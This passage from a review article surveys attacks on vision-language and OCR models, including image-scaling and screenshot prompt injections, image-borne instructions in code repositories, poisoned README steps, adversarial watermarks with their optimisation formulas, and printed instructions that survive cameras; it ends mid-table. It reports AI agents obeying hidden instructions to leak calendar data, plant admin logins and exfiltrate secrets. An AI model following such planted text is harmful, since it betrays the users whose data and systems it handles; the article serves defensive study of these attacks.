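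In August 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits used the effect for prompt injection, as described in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*. Its researchers first worked out which shrinking method each product used, because an image made for one method may not work with another. They then took pictures with large dark areas and adjusted the pixels there so that the background turned red in the shrunken copy, while the letters stayed black and stood out much more clearly than at full size.

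The main demonstration used the Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool for Gemini. A user uploaded a picture that looked harmless, but its scaled-down copy contained an instruction, which Gemini followed by sending the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker's e-mail address. Gemini sent the data through Zapier, a service that connects applications. By default, the Zapier connection was configured to approve every action without asking the user. The hidden instruction would have done much less damage if the user had needed to confirm the e-mail.

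Trail of Bits reports that the attack also worked on Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Google's Vertex AI Studio, and another company's assistant, Genspark. The Gemini CLI showed no preview of the image, and Vertex AI Studio showed only the full-size original, so even a careful user would not have seen the shrunken version that the model received. The firm advises developers to limit the size of uploads rather than shrink them, and to show users the image that the model receives.

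The post explains the mechanism well and demonstrates it on several products. It doesn't report how many attempts failed, whether anyone unfamiliar with the pictures looked at them, or how Google responded. The method also depends on controlling individual pixels in the file. When a printed page is scanned, the scanner creates a new grid of pixels that the attacker can't align with the original grid.

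### What case reports can establish

The Trail of Bits post is a case report. It shows that somebody steered a product at least once, which proves that the product has a weakness. To learn how often the attack works, a researcher has to count the failures too. Claude 4.5 gave the attacker's answer to only 2% of Ding and colleagues' science questions, but one of those answers would have been enough for a case report. A researcher who wants to know whether an instruction is hidden also has to show it to people who don't know it is there.

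Selection bias is also a problem, because security companies chose most of the published cases and have an interest in showing that products are unsafe. Chaikin and Sahib, who wrote *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, work for Brave, which makes a web browser. They tested Comet, a rival browser from Perplexity with a built-in AI assistant. When a user took a screenshot of a web page and asked about it, the assistant also followed instructions written on the page in faint light blue on yellow. The instructions could direct it to use the browser's tools in accounts where the user was logged in.

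Brave reported the problem to Perplexity on October 1, 2025 and published it on October 21. The timeline in Brave's post lists no reply from Perplexity. Because Comet's code is closed, Chaikin and Sahib couldn't tell whether the model had read the faint text itself or received it from OCR software. This affects how to fix the problem, because a developer can filter OCR output before it reaches the model, but not text the model reads directly from the pixels.

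Chaikin and Sahib also describe an attack on another browser, Fellou, using visible instructions. Fellou showed some resistance to hidden text but followed visible text on a page as soon as the user asked it to go there. Both browsers were vulnerable because they gave text from a stranger's page as much authority as the user's request.

### InkJect and white text

On July 1, 2026, the security vendor DeepKeep (2026) announced an attack it calls *InkJect*. The attacker puts an image containing instructions in a public code repository. When a developer asks a model to build something based on that repository, the model retrieves the image and follows the instructions. In the one example DeepKeep describes, a developer asked for a basic information page on a website. The model also added a login system with administrator credentials, which would have given the attacker control of the site.

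DeepKeep names four vulnerable models: Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI. It says success rates differed between them but gives no figures. It also says it informed both developers, and reports no reply from either. The announcement promotes a company that sells protection against such attacks, and it exaggerates how new this one is. According to DeepKeep, hardly more than one academic paper had dealt with the subject, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues were already testing written instructions in images in 2023.

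DeepKeep's technical director says that models which refused a typed attack obeyed the same instruction in an image. Liu and colleagues found the opposite for harmless commands in documents. Both results can be true, because a developer who asks a model to build a feature from a repository's files has invited it to take directions from them. Gemini also obeyed the instructions in Liu and colleagues' page images when the user gave it permission.

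DeepKeep lists white text on a white background among its hiding techniques. In an image, the letters must differ from the background by at least one brightness step, because a model can't read letters with exactly the same pixel values as the background. DeepKeep's other technique was to skew the text so that the models could read it but OCR-based scanners couldn't. A person can easily see skewed text in an ordinary colour.

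In a PDF file, however, white text can be invisible and still reach a model through the file's stored text. People have tried to benefit from this outside security demonstrations. In 2025, research preprints were found to contain instructions in white type for any language model used in peer review to give the paper a favourable verdict.

Finding an instruction in white text in a preprint doesn't show that it changed a review. It could have done so only if a reviewer gave the file to a service that read the stored text, and it would not have shown up in print. Such text is therefore poor evidence about what a model might find on a printed page that a person has checked.

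### Images that nobody opens and text that nobody questions

Later in July 2026, the ASSET Research Group, an academic team, published a related attack on coding assistants. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes how it works. The attacker proposes a change that adds a PNG image and a file of guidelines for AI assistants to a software project. The guidelines refer to the image, which contains the harmful instructions. When an assistant later works on an ordinary task, it reads the image, collects passwords or other secrets from the project's files and writes them into the code in disguised form.

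Digital Trends' *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* describes work by Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga. They didn't need to make the text hard to see, because they expected a person reviewing the code to skip the image. Text meant to get past a clerk would have to be much better hidden, since the clerk does look at the page.

The group compared coding tools as well as models. In two of the tools, Cursor and Antigravity, Claude Sonnet read the image and wrote the secrets into the code. In Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code, the same model read the same guidelines and refused, and Claude Code also refused with every other model the group tried. According to Malwarebytes, the tool mattered more than the model because it controls which files to load and which guidelines to trust. The article doesn't give the number of trials for any combination or report any response from the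 makers of the tools. Because the same model can be vulnerable in one product and not in another, a list of "vulnerable models" such as DeepKeep's is hard to interpret.

People can also miss an instruction in plain sight. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports on a study of 500 README files, the text files that explain how to set up a software project. The researchers gave each one an extra step that looked like normal setup but sent private files to an outside server. AI agents carried out the step in up to 85% of cases when it was in the README and in about 91% when it was two links away.

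The study also had 15 people each read three of the files and flag anything unusual. None identified the malicious step. In 40% of the reviews they commented only on grammar or wording, and in 6.6% they suspected that something was wrong without finding it. With a sample this small, as many as 18% of such reviewers might still spot the step.

These reviewers could read every word, but they missed the instruction because it looked like it belonged there. A setup guide is full of commands, so one more attracts little attention. A readable instruction to software would probably stand out more in a letter to an office, which normally contains none.

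## Attacks on text recognition and document-reading models

Slight noise is hard to see against grass or skin in a photograph, but a scanned letter is mostly white paper, where every darkened pixel can show. Chen and Xu (2020), in *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, gave this as a reason why ordinary perturbations would make a reader suspicious. Attacks on white paper also require larger changes. In *FAWA*, Chen, Sun and Xu (2020) made an OCR program read "parts" as "ports" and needed 72% less change, measured by mean squared error, on a grey background than on a white one. They attribute the difference to the lower contrast on grey.

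Printed characters have sharp edges and carry a lot of meaning in few pixels. Closing the left side of a 3 makes an 8, and one wrong digit can add thousands to an invoice. Models also need high-resolution images of pages, which give an attacker more pixel values to change, although resizing an image can make those changes ineffective.

Each letter in a transcript is either right or wrong, whereas a description of a photograph can be vague and still acceptable. A clerk who doubts a total can check it against the page, so the attacker needs an error that nobody thinks to check. In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, Congzheng Song and Vitaly Shmatikov point out that small perturbations typically make OCR software reject the image or produce gibberish. Even when the false text is readable, the context can expose the error. If the software turns "Tuesday, May 19" into "Thursday,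 May 18", the weekday no longer matches the date.

### Transcripts and direct answers

An OCR program such as Tesseract finds the blocks of text on a page, cuts them into lines and rescales each line. A neural network then moves along the line and, at each position, gives a probability for every character and for a blank. To get the text, the program merges repeated characters and drops the blanks, so the row "c, a, a, blank, t, t" becomes "cat". Many rows give the same text, and the probability of a text t is the sum over all of them:

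$$p(t \mid x) = \sum_{a \in A(t)} \; \prod_{i=1}^{M} P_i(a_i)$$

Here x is the image of the line, A(t) is the set of rows that reduce to t, and $P_i(a_i)$ is the probability of character $a_i$ at position i. An attacker who wants the false text t′ looks for an altered image x′ that makes it likely while changing little:

$$\min_{x'} \; -c\,\log p(t' \mid x') + \|x' - x\|_2^2$$

The constant c sets how much weight the attacker gives to success relative to keeping the change small. The network uses neighbouring letters to recognise each letter, so a change that turns "include" into "exclude" may not turn "internally" into "externally".

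This attack doesn't depend on the user's question, because the text recognition program transcribes the page before that question reaches a language model. It also leaves evidence in the transcript, which anyone can compare with the page. OCR-free models answer directly from the page image without producing a transcript, so an attacker can target the answer itself, and the user has only that answer to check.

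Text recognition and document-reading models can fail in three ways. The model may be unable to read the text and give wrong answers that nobody chose. It may report false content that the attacker chose. Or it may follow an instruction that a person can't see on the page. Published success rates often combine these failures, even though their consequences differ. For example, an unreadable invoice causes a delay, while a false total can cause a wrong payment.

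### False words from OCR software

Song and Shmatikov showed in 2018 that an attacker with full access to Tesseract could choose what it read. They rendered 120 pairs of opposites with similar spellings, such as "hire" and "fire" or "ascend" and "descend", in four typefaces, each in four styles, and altered the images to make Tesseract read a word as its opposite. This worked on between 79% and 97% of the altered images, depending on the font. Tesseract had read at least 96% of the clean images correctly in every font.

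They then altered images of two of Hillary Clinton's published emails. In an invitation to a dinner, Tesseract read "Tuesday, May 19" as "Thursday, May 21", "5 minutes" as "50 minutes" and the sender's name, Terry, as Jerry. In a NATO statement about Afghanistan, it read "increase" as "decrease" in two places, so that the United States appeared to be withdrawing troops while its allies sent more. They chose these two emails as examples, but more than a quarter of the 7,945 emails in the collection contained at least one word from the list of opposites.

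When software processes the transcript and nobody reads it, the false words needn't make sense. Song and Shmatikov altered images of 250 film reviews that a classifier had correctly sorted into favourable and unfavourable. Working from the OCR transcripts of the altered images, the classifier got only 5% right. In one review, the OCR software read "the best of the" as "too mess too the", which anyone reading the transcript would have noticed.

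Apart from the one word that they got through a printer and scanner, Song and Shmatikov's results are all for digital images.

### Watermarks as cover

People expect grey lettering such as "confidential" behind the text of a document and tend to ignore it, so Chen and Xu used such lettering to hide perturbations. They attacked an open OCR model for Chinese with 158 sentences, replacing one character in each with another of similar shape and opposite meaning. Each pixel could change by up to a fifth of the brightness range, more than six times the usual limit of 8/255.

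The table compares changes anywhere in the image with changes confined to a watermark or to the edges of the letters, where they look like a printing fault. The researchers computed all the changes on the Chinese model and also tried the images on Tesseract. Figures are percentages of sentences.

| Where the changes were | Chosen text, Chinese model | Any error, Chinese model | Chosen text, Tesseract | Any error, Tesseract |
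|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 92.4 | 93.7 | 19.6 | 84.2 |
| Watermark | 60.8 | 61.4 | 19.0 | 88.0 |
| Edges of letters | 87.3 | 88.0 | 19.6 | 83.5 |
| Ordinary watermark, no attack | – | 37.9 | – | 17.1 |

Confining the changes to a watermark reduced the attacker's successes by about a third, partly because Chen and Xu always put the watermark in the same place. The Tesseract columns show that most images that disrupted the Chinese model also disrupted Tesseract, but fewer than one in five produced the intended text. Even those successes may have little to do with the attack, because three very different sets of changes gave almost the same rate. Tesseract may simply tend to confuse these similar characters in any noisy image. A test with random noise would have settled this.

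Chen and Xu also put a watermark over part of a company's annual report. The model then misread several figures, including alcohol revenue, which it read as about 816 million yuan instead of 316 million.

*FAWA* improved the method by placing the watermark over the word to be changed. The attack then succeeded every time on the open-source program Calamari-OCR, for single letters and whole words, in five fonts. It could make the program read a word as any other of the same length, such as "tennis" as "amazon". With a few coloured watermarks, the researchers made the program read a favourable film review as an unfavourable one. It read "funniest" as "scariest" and "best" as "worst", and inserted a "not" before "definitely worth a rental".

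When Chen and colleagues moved the watermark about ten pixels to the side, so that it no longer covered the target letter, the attack's success rate fell below 50% in four of the five fonts. Even an ordinary watermark reduced the program's accuracy from 100% to between 53% and 77% in four fonts, and to 7% in thin Courier type, so the attacker only had to control which errors the program made.

Neither paper tested whether people notice anything odd about the watermarks.

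### Forged answers about invoices

*Counterfeit Answers* targeted models' answers to questions about a document rather than their transcripts of it. Marco Pintore and colleagues tested the attack on two small OCR-free models, Pix2Struct and Donut, using 1,000 real invoices and five questions about each. They had full access to both models and knew the questions in advance. A real attacker could plausibly know the questions too, because a company that processes invoices automatically may ask the same ones about every invoice.

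Each model resizes and otherwise prepares images in its own way, so the researchers also rebuilt these steps in a form that let them trace each original pixel's effect. They then saved the altered invoices and tested them on the unmodified models.

When pixels across the page were changed by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, Pix2Struct gave the attacker's answer to a single question nearly 100% of the time. Donut needed changes of up to 32/255 and gave the attacker's answer just under 80% of the time. The researchers also confined the changes to a square in the bottom right corner, which would be about 3 centimetres wide on an A4 page, and allowed changes of up to 96/255. This worked almost every time on Pix2Struct but less than 20% of the time on Donut. Answers to other questions about the same invoice mostly stayed the same, so a clerk who checked one of them would probably find nothing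 wrong.

The attack became harder when it had to control several answers at once. An attempt counted as successful only if every targeted answer was exactly right. On Donut, the success rate was close to zero with just two questions, while on Pix2Struct it fell more slowly.

The main experiment shows less than the paper's title suggests. Pintore and colleagues took their target answers from a fixed list of five stock phrases, and for a single question the target was always "No Answer". The near-perfect success rate on Pix2Struct is therefore the rate at which the model gave that phrase, and a clerk who receives "No Answer" will probably look at the invoice. They argue that the method would work for any text, including a false amount, which is plausible given how precisely they controlled the output. But a believable wrong total has to replace a number that the model can read clearly on the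 page, and they didn't measure how often that succeeds.

In a second set of tests, the researchers aimed only to make answers wrong. A single round of changes was often enough, but the effect didn't spread to questions they had left out of the computation. Some of the wrong answers may not be due to the attack, because both models already read these invoices poorly. On clean invoices, Pix2Struct scored 51% and Donut 41%, where 100% means that every answer matches the correct one.

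### An attack that sees only the transcript

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, tried to do without access to the model. Their target was DeepSeek-OCR, an open model that turns a page image into formatted text, but they treated it like a commercial service that returns only a transcript. They added random noise u to the page, then subtracted the same noise, and compared how similar the two transcripts were to the target. Repeating this with q different noise patterns gave an estimate of which way to change the pixels:

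$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q} \frac{L(x'+h\,u_j) - L(x'-h\,u_j)}{2h}\; u_j$$

L is a score computed from the transcript, and h sets the strength of the noise. With four patterns per step and 20 steps, the attack needs at most 181 queries per page.

The attack mostly failed. The researchers counted a page as a success if the similarity between the new transcript and the original fell to 0.05 or less, on a scale where identical texts score 1. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, none of the nine English pages they completed succeeded. On Chinese pages, where they tried to replace particular fields, the attack didn't change the transcript at all.

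Sun and colleagues emphasise that the number of queries doesn't grow with the size of the page. But the estimate gets less accurate as the page grows. A page with a million colour pixels has three million values, and four random patterns can explore only four directions among them, so the estimated direction is almost at right angles to the best one. This probably explains much of the failure, so the result is weak evidence of how DeepSeek-OCR would withstand an attacker who has its weights, which anyone can download.

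Nine pages are also too few to rule out a success rate as high as 28%, and a transcript with even one wrong digit would have counted as a failure. On a demonstration page outside the main test, the model looped, repeating a passage until the transcript grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters. Sun and colleagues present this as an illustration and do not say how often it happens.

### A watermark that hides the page from the model

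Han, Dang and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence on full pages in *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*. They repeated the word "confidential" diagonally across each page in translucent grey, then changed only the pixels inside the watermark's letters, which covered about 8% of the page. Each of these pixels could change by up to half the brightness range, about 16 times the usual limit of 8/255.

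They needed the model's vision encoder but no questions or answers. Instead of moving the page's embeddings toward a target, their method moves them away from where they started. Write $z_i$ for the embedding of one piece of the clean page and $z'_i$ for the same piece with the altered watermark. The attack tries to reduce

$$\ell_i = \max\big(0,\; \cos(z_i, z'_i)\big)$$

to zero, the point at which the two have nothing in common by this measure. Averaging over the whole page has a drawback, because a small region could stay intact and still give the model its answer. Han and colleagues therefore divided the page into R regions with average scores $s_1$ to $s_R$ and minimised

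$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} e^{\beta s_r}\Big)$$

which gives most weight to the regions that have changed least. With β set to 10, two regions scoring 0.1 and 0.9 have a combined score of 0.83 instead of 0.5. This change raised the success rate on Qwen2.5-VL from 87.60% to 96.81%, and on InternVL2.5 from 69.69% to 71.93%.

The main test used 1,285 pages and 5,349 questions from DocVQA, a standard collection of questions about document images. An attack succeeded if the model had answered a question correctly on the clean page and then gave a wrong answer, an irrelevant one or none. An AI model judged the answers. The figures are percentages.

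| Page | Qwen2.5-VL, exact answers | Qwen2.5-VL, attack success | InternVL2.5, exact answers | InternVL2.5, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 86.51 | – | 85.38 | – |
| Ordinary watermark | 82.70 | 4.01 | 77.34 | 8.90 |
| Random changes inside the letters | 81.81 | 5.21 | 77.98 | 8.29 |
| Computed changes inside the letters | 2.03 | 96.81 | 18.32 | 71.93 |

The controls make this result convincing. An ordinary watermark affects these models far less than it affected Calamari-OCR, and adding random changes of about the same size in the same places had hardly any further effect. The damage must therefore come from the particular pattern of changes.

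The watermark doesn't have to cover the text to work on Qwen. On 200 of the pages, the researchers moved the watermark into the background so that little more than 1% of it lay within blocks of text. Attack success on Qwen was 99.05%, slightly higher than with the watermark over the text. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that a related Qwen model spreads information from one part of a page across the rest. On InternVL, which cuts a large page into tiles and encodes them separately, success fell from 64.13% to 21.62%.

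A test on MinerU2.5, a program that converts pages into structured text, shows that the failure can start with page layout. MinerU first works out the layout of a page, then reads each block. On 1,651 pages, the altered watermark raised the average error from 0.06 to 0.84, on a scale where 1 means that nothing matches. Han and colleagues then swapped the layouts of the clean and altered versions of 200 pages. The error was 0.07 when MinerU read the altered pages using the clean layouts, and 0.84 when it read the clean pages using the altered layouts. MinerU could still recognise the letters, but the watermark made it read the wrong parts of the page.

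#### What the readers judged

Fifteen volunteers, recruited through contacts at a university, each looked at 200 pages, seeing only one version of each page. They could zoom in and take as long as they liked. For every page, they judged whether all the original text, numbers and symbols were readable, and whether they could read at least one complete copy of the watermark. Each version received 750 ratings.

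| Page | All text readable | Watermark readable |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 99.2% | – |
| Ordinary watermark | 98.4% | 95.6% |
| Altered to attack Qwen2.5-VL | 97.9% | 94.8% |
| Altered to attack InternVL2.5 | 97.6% | 94.3% |

The ordinary watermark and the one aimed at Qwen differed by four ratings out of 750. People could evidently still read pages about which Qwen gave almost no exact answers, although the volunteers only reported being able to read the text and didn't have to copy it out.

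The researchers asked readers whether the words were legible, but not whether anything looked wrong. An ordinary letter in the watermark is an even grey, with a brightness of about 178 on white paper. The attack typically changed a letter's pixels by 31 brightness steps for Qwen and 51 for InternVL, so the letters probably looked mottled. A reader could notice this and still truthfully answer that every word was legible. The ratings are therefore no evidence that the tampering would get past a clerk who was looking for it.

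#### Limits of the watermark attack

An attacker would have to know which family of models the recipient uses. Watermarks computed on InternVL made Qwen answer 11.35% of questions wrong, compared with 5.20% for an ordinary watermark. Watermarks computed on Qwen made InternVL answer 12.29% wrong, compared with 9.46%. The attack transferred much better within a family. A smaller InternVL model failed on 50.07% of questions, compared with 12.06% for the ordinary watermark, and the attack also transferred between two versions of LLaVA. Han and colleagues didn't test any commercial model.

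Resizing also weakened the attack. When the software limited the longer side of the page to 1,920 pixels, the success rate on Qwen dropped from 97.62% to 25.33%, and at 1,280 pixels it was 16.58%. An ordinary watermark at those sizes caused 7.65% and 9.09% of answers to fail. Preparing the attack watermark for several sizes raised its success rates to 40.90% and 32.89%, but lowered success at the original size. InternVL was less sensitive to resizing, and even at 1,280 pixels the basic attack succeeded 48.89% of the time.

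The most important limitation is that the attacker can't choose the result. In one published example, Qwen output a quantity as "100,000,000 pounds" when the page had 26,761. A clerk would probably question that number. The success rate counts such answers together with irrelevant and missing ones, so it doesn't measure how many of the errors would pass as correct.

### Instructions on documents

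None of these researchers got a model to obey an instruction hidden on a page. The watermark attack on Qwen and InternVL couldn't, because it only pushes embeddings away from the original. Pintore and colleagues suggest that their method could make a document model output a command for a second model to carry out, but the longest phrase they tried was "I won't tell you", and they didn't connect a second model. Models sometimes followed the commands that Liu and colleagues put on pages, but those commands were plainly visible.

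An attacker could also target the OCR software that passes text to a language model, though nobody appears to have tried this. *FAWA* replaced whole words with others of the same length, so an attacker with full access to the OCR program might turn a harmless sentence into a command one word at a time. The language model would then receive the command as typed text, the form that most of Liu and colleagues' models obeyed more readily.

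Such an attack would need a watermark or other marks over every word it changed. It would also leave the command in plain letters in the transcript, where a clerk could find it by comparing the transcript with the page. A model that reads the page directly produces a transcript only if someone asks for one, and that transcript could contain the same errors.

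## What survives printing, scanning and photographing

Every attack on documents described so far reached the model as a file, except for one scanned word. A paper letter is printed and scanned first, and both steps change the pixels. Whether an attack still works depends on how coarse and strong its marks are and whether the attacker prepared them for printing.

### From file to paper and back

An office laser printer can put a dot of black toner on a spot or leave it blank, but it can't print a paler dot. To make grey, it divides the page into small cells and prints only some of the possible dots in each, a technique called halftoning. At reading distance, the dots blend into an even tone. Suppose a printer has 600 dots per inch and a screen of 106 lines per inch, meaning 106 rows of cells to the inch. Each cell then has room for about 32 dots, and each dot changes the cell's brightness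 by about 8 steps:

$$\left(\frac{600}{106}\right)^2 \approx 32 \qquad\qquad \frac{255}{32} \approx 8$$

A perturbation at the usual budget of 8/255 therefore changes about one dot per cell, and a smaller one may not change any. Each cell also covers about eight pixels of a 300-dot-per-inch image, so if a perturbation darkens four of them and brightens the other four, most of the change cancels.

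The printed dots are larger than this calculation assumes, because they are round and must overlap to avoid leaving white gaps in solid black areas. A round dot that covers its whole square has 57% more area than the square, so a lone dot darkens its cell by 12 or 13 steps instead of 8. Ink also spreads along the paper's fibres, and the paper's texture adds light and dark patches.

A sheet rarely lies straight on the scanner. A tilt of half a degree shifts one end of an A4 page sideways by about 2.6 millimetres relative to the other, or 31 pixels at 300 dots per inch. Software can rotate the image back, but it computes each new pixel from several old ones, which adds to the blur from the scanner's optics. Many scanners then raise the contrast and turn the background white, which can erase faint marks along with the tint of the paper. If the scanner saves the page as a JPEG, compression removes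 more fine detail.

The software around the model may then shrink the page. Reducing its height from 3,508 to 1,024 pixels averages nearly 12 pixels into one. If an attacker has raised or lowered each pixel's value by 8 steps, independently of its neighbours, the average typically changes by only 2.3 steps. A change in the same direction over a larger area keeps its full strength, so the attacker has to use coarser patterns.

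The printer is a weaker obstacle than this example suggests, because the person who posts a letter also chooses how to print it. At 2,400 dots per inch and the same screen, a cell has room for about 513 dots, and each one changes the brightness by only half a step. The attacker still can't control the scanner or the resizing. If the office instead receives a file and prints and scans it on its own machines, the office controls the whole process.

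### The first printed attacks

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether perturbations survive printing even when they were not designed to survive it. They printed altered images on an office printer at 600 dots per inch and photographed the sheets with a phone, in ordinary indoor light and from roughly straight ahead. They then cropped the printed images out of the phone pictures and gave them to the image classifier Inception v3.

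They computed the perturbations with the single-step fast gradient sign method, a method that repeated smaller steps, and a third method that also repeated steps but moved the image toward the label the classifier considered least likely. For each method and budget, they used 102 randomly chosen photographs. The table shows the *destruction rate*, the percentage of successful attacks that stopped working after printing and photographing.

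| Method | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 61.1 | 46.7 | 33.3 | 12.5 |
| Repeated steps | 71.7 | 52.4 | 52.1 | 40.4 |
| Repeated steps toward the least likely label | 82.1 | 90.3 | 86.3 | 72.2 |

The crudest changes, made in a single step, survived best. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated steps produce subtler patterns, which are easier to destroy. At 16/255, the classifier correctly labelled 36.4% of the single-step images after they were printed and photographed, compared with 79.8% of the clean ones. At 4/255, changes toward the least likely label had almost no effect after printing and photographing. The classifier correctly labelled only 9.8% of these images as files but 75.8% as photographed prints, compared with 76.8% of the clean prints.

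An attacker can't reliably predict these losses by testing the file. Kurakin and colleagues repeated the experiment using only images that the classifier had confidently mislabelled before printing. The destruction rate rose from 72.2% to 87.5% for the least-likely-label method at 16/255, but fell from 12.5% to 5.1% for the single-step method. High confidence was therefore a useful sign that an image would survive only for the single-step method.

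They also counted an attack as surviving if the classifier still gave any wrong label. Someone who alters an invoice usually wants a particular wrong amount, and the experiment didn't measure how often the attacker's chosen label survived.

Kurakin and colleagues tested distortions separately in software, on attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the attacks made with the first two methods and fewer than 20% of those made with the third. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80–90% of the attacks made with repeated steps.

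The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that these printed images seem to work only directly in front of the camera, with little variation in light, distance or angle. A flatbed scanner provides almost exactly these conditions, so this limitation probably does little to protect systems that read scanned letters.

### Changes prepared for paper

An attacker can improve the odds by including the distortions in the computation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, call their version of this *expectation over transformation*. Instead of optimising an image for one exact set of pixels, they optimise its average result over many randomly distorted copies:

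$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y \mid t(x')\big) \;-\; \lambda\,\big\|\mathrm{LAB}(t(x'))-\mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\big\|_2\Big]$$

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one and y the label the attacker wants. T is the range of distortions the attacker expects, and t is one distortion drawn from it at random. LAB is a colour space in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people. The constant λ sets how heavily the attacker penalises visible changes. In each round, the program draws new distortions and adjusts the pixels so that the model is more likely to output y under them.

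Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs to make a classifier give each one a label chosen by the attacker. They tested each photograph under 1,000 random distortions, using rotation, shifting, rescaling, noise and changes in brightness. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's label 96.4% of the time. They simulated all the distortions and didn't print the photographs.

They 3D-printed two objects with altered surfaces, after adding lighting, camera noise and errors in printed colour to the simulation. In 100 photographs of each object from different angles, the classifier identified the turtle as a rifle 82% of the time and the baseball as an espresso 59% of the time. An attack can therefore work even if the simulation doesn't exactly match the physical process. The disadvantage for the attacker is that withstanding a wider range of distortions generally requires a larger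 perturbation.

Text on paper has proved harder to attack. In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, Song and Shmatikov accounted for rescaling when computing their changes, printed the result on A4 paper and scanned it at 72 dots per inch. Tesseract read the printed word "superiority" as "inferiority". The change had an L2 distance of 14.3, about five times that of a comparable change made only for the screen, and the printed word looked much noisier.

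Changes this large usually make Tesseract reject the image and return no text. In a test on 500 images of single words, the rejection rate rose with the size of the change. Tesseract even rejected an image of the word "implicitly" that had a change of only 2.34. Song and Shmatikov report that some of their printed examples worked, but they show only one and give no success rate.

Tesseract's tendency to reject altered pages is not a general defence. Commercial vision-language models answered many of the blurred and noisy requests in Cisco's tests, so they may accept a page that Tesseract would reject. Scanning in pure black and white might help more. Another OCR program, OCRopus, first turns every pixel fully black or fully white, which according to Song and Shmatikov destroys almost the whole perturbation. A black-and-white scan should have a similar effect on faint greys, but it could also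 erase pale text that belongs on the page.

#### Small changes that survived

Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, challenge the idea that changes must be large to survive. Instead of simulating the printer and camera, they used real ones in every round of the computation. They printed the current version of the images, photographed the sheet and measured how wrong the classifier was about the photographs. They then needed to know which way to change each pixel, but nobody can calculate a slope through a sheet of paper. To get around this, they wrote the whole physical process as a fixed correction C added to the digital image:

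$$f\big(d(x+\delta)\big) = f(x+\delta+C), \qquad C = d(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)$$

Here f is the classifier and d is everything that printing, photographing and cropping do to the image. C isn't really fixed, but darkening a pixel in the file normally darkens the same spot in the photograph, so the calculated direction is usually right. That is enough, because the method ignores the size of the slope.

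The experiment used six photographs, a 600-dpi colour laser printer and a phone camera. The classifier, ResNet-50, recognised five of the six clean photographs both as files and on paper. The table shows how many it recognised after 12 rounds of changes.

| Budget | Ordinary attack, file | Ordinary attack, paper | Printer in the loop, file | Printer in the loop, paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
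| 4/255 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 16/255 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

With the printer in the loop, a budget of 4/255 was enough to make the classifier misclassify all six printed photographs. That is half the change in brightness from adding one dot per cell in the example above. The smaller change was probably enough because brightness varies across a photograph, so some cells are already close to the point where the printer would add a dot. A change of four steps would push about half of them past it, and the average over many cells would shift by the right amount. On blank paper, every cell starts from the same value, so a small change might add a dot to every cell or to none.

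The result shows that the dot calculation isn't a safe limit, but the experiment was small. With six images, the classifier's true accuracy could be as high as 39%. Xu and colleagues photographed each printout once, so they didn't measure whether the same sheet would work a second time. They counted any wrong label as a success. They also had full access to the classifier and used the same printer and phone throughout, but someone who posts a letter wouldn't have the recipient's scanner.

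Either method would work in principle on a vision-language model. The attacker would replace the probability of a label with that of a chosen answer, and average over likely questions as well as distortions. Using a real printer would be slow. Song and Shmatikov needed 1,000 rounds of changes for each word on screen, which would mean printing and scanning 1,000 sheets. A simulation avoids printing, but its errors matter more when the attacker needs an exact sentence than when any wrong label will do.

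### Printed instructions in front of a camera

Researchers have tested printed instructions on vision-language models, but with text that people can read. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (2026), Ling, Hu and colleagues used a small ground vehicle that sent its camera images to a model, which chose the vehicle's next movement. They put printed instructions on paper bags, books and posters along the route. The text addressed the model by the name they had given it, Nova, and told it to output a particular word. In a preliminary test, four models ignored an instruction addressed to "Bob" and followed the same instruction addressed to "Nova".

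The researchers didn't know the user's request in advance. An AI model wrote 100 possible instructions, and the researchers chose the one that an open model could read most reliably in simulated scenes. An attempt counted as a success if the target word appeared in the reply. In the tests with the vehicle, success rates ranged from 80% for Llama 3.2 to 98% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two early Gemini models.

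These rates may overstate the effect of the printed text, because Ling and colleagues don't report how often the target word appeared without it. One of their example targets, "stop", was also a normal command for the vehicle. In a separate lighting test, Llama's success rate in daylight was only 61%. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

Distance and angle mattered much more than light. Success rates fell from 81–99% at one metre to 5–36% at five metres. At a viewing angle of 60 degrees, they fell to 3–31%, although ten volunteers still rated the text's legibility 3 out of 5 on average. A page on a scanner is flat, evenly lit and fills the image, so the clerk's model would receive a clearer image than the vehicle did.

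Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, tested a wider range of models with more than 200 pictures taken through Meta's smart glasses. They placed printed instructions in rooms. One, next to an exit sign, told the model to give the opposite direction. This attack counted as successful only if the model gave the wrong direction without mentioning that it came from the text. The table shows success rates in percent for three of the six goals, in bright light and within two metres.

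| Model | Refuse the task | Wrong direction | Miss a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
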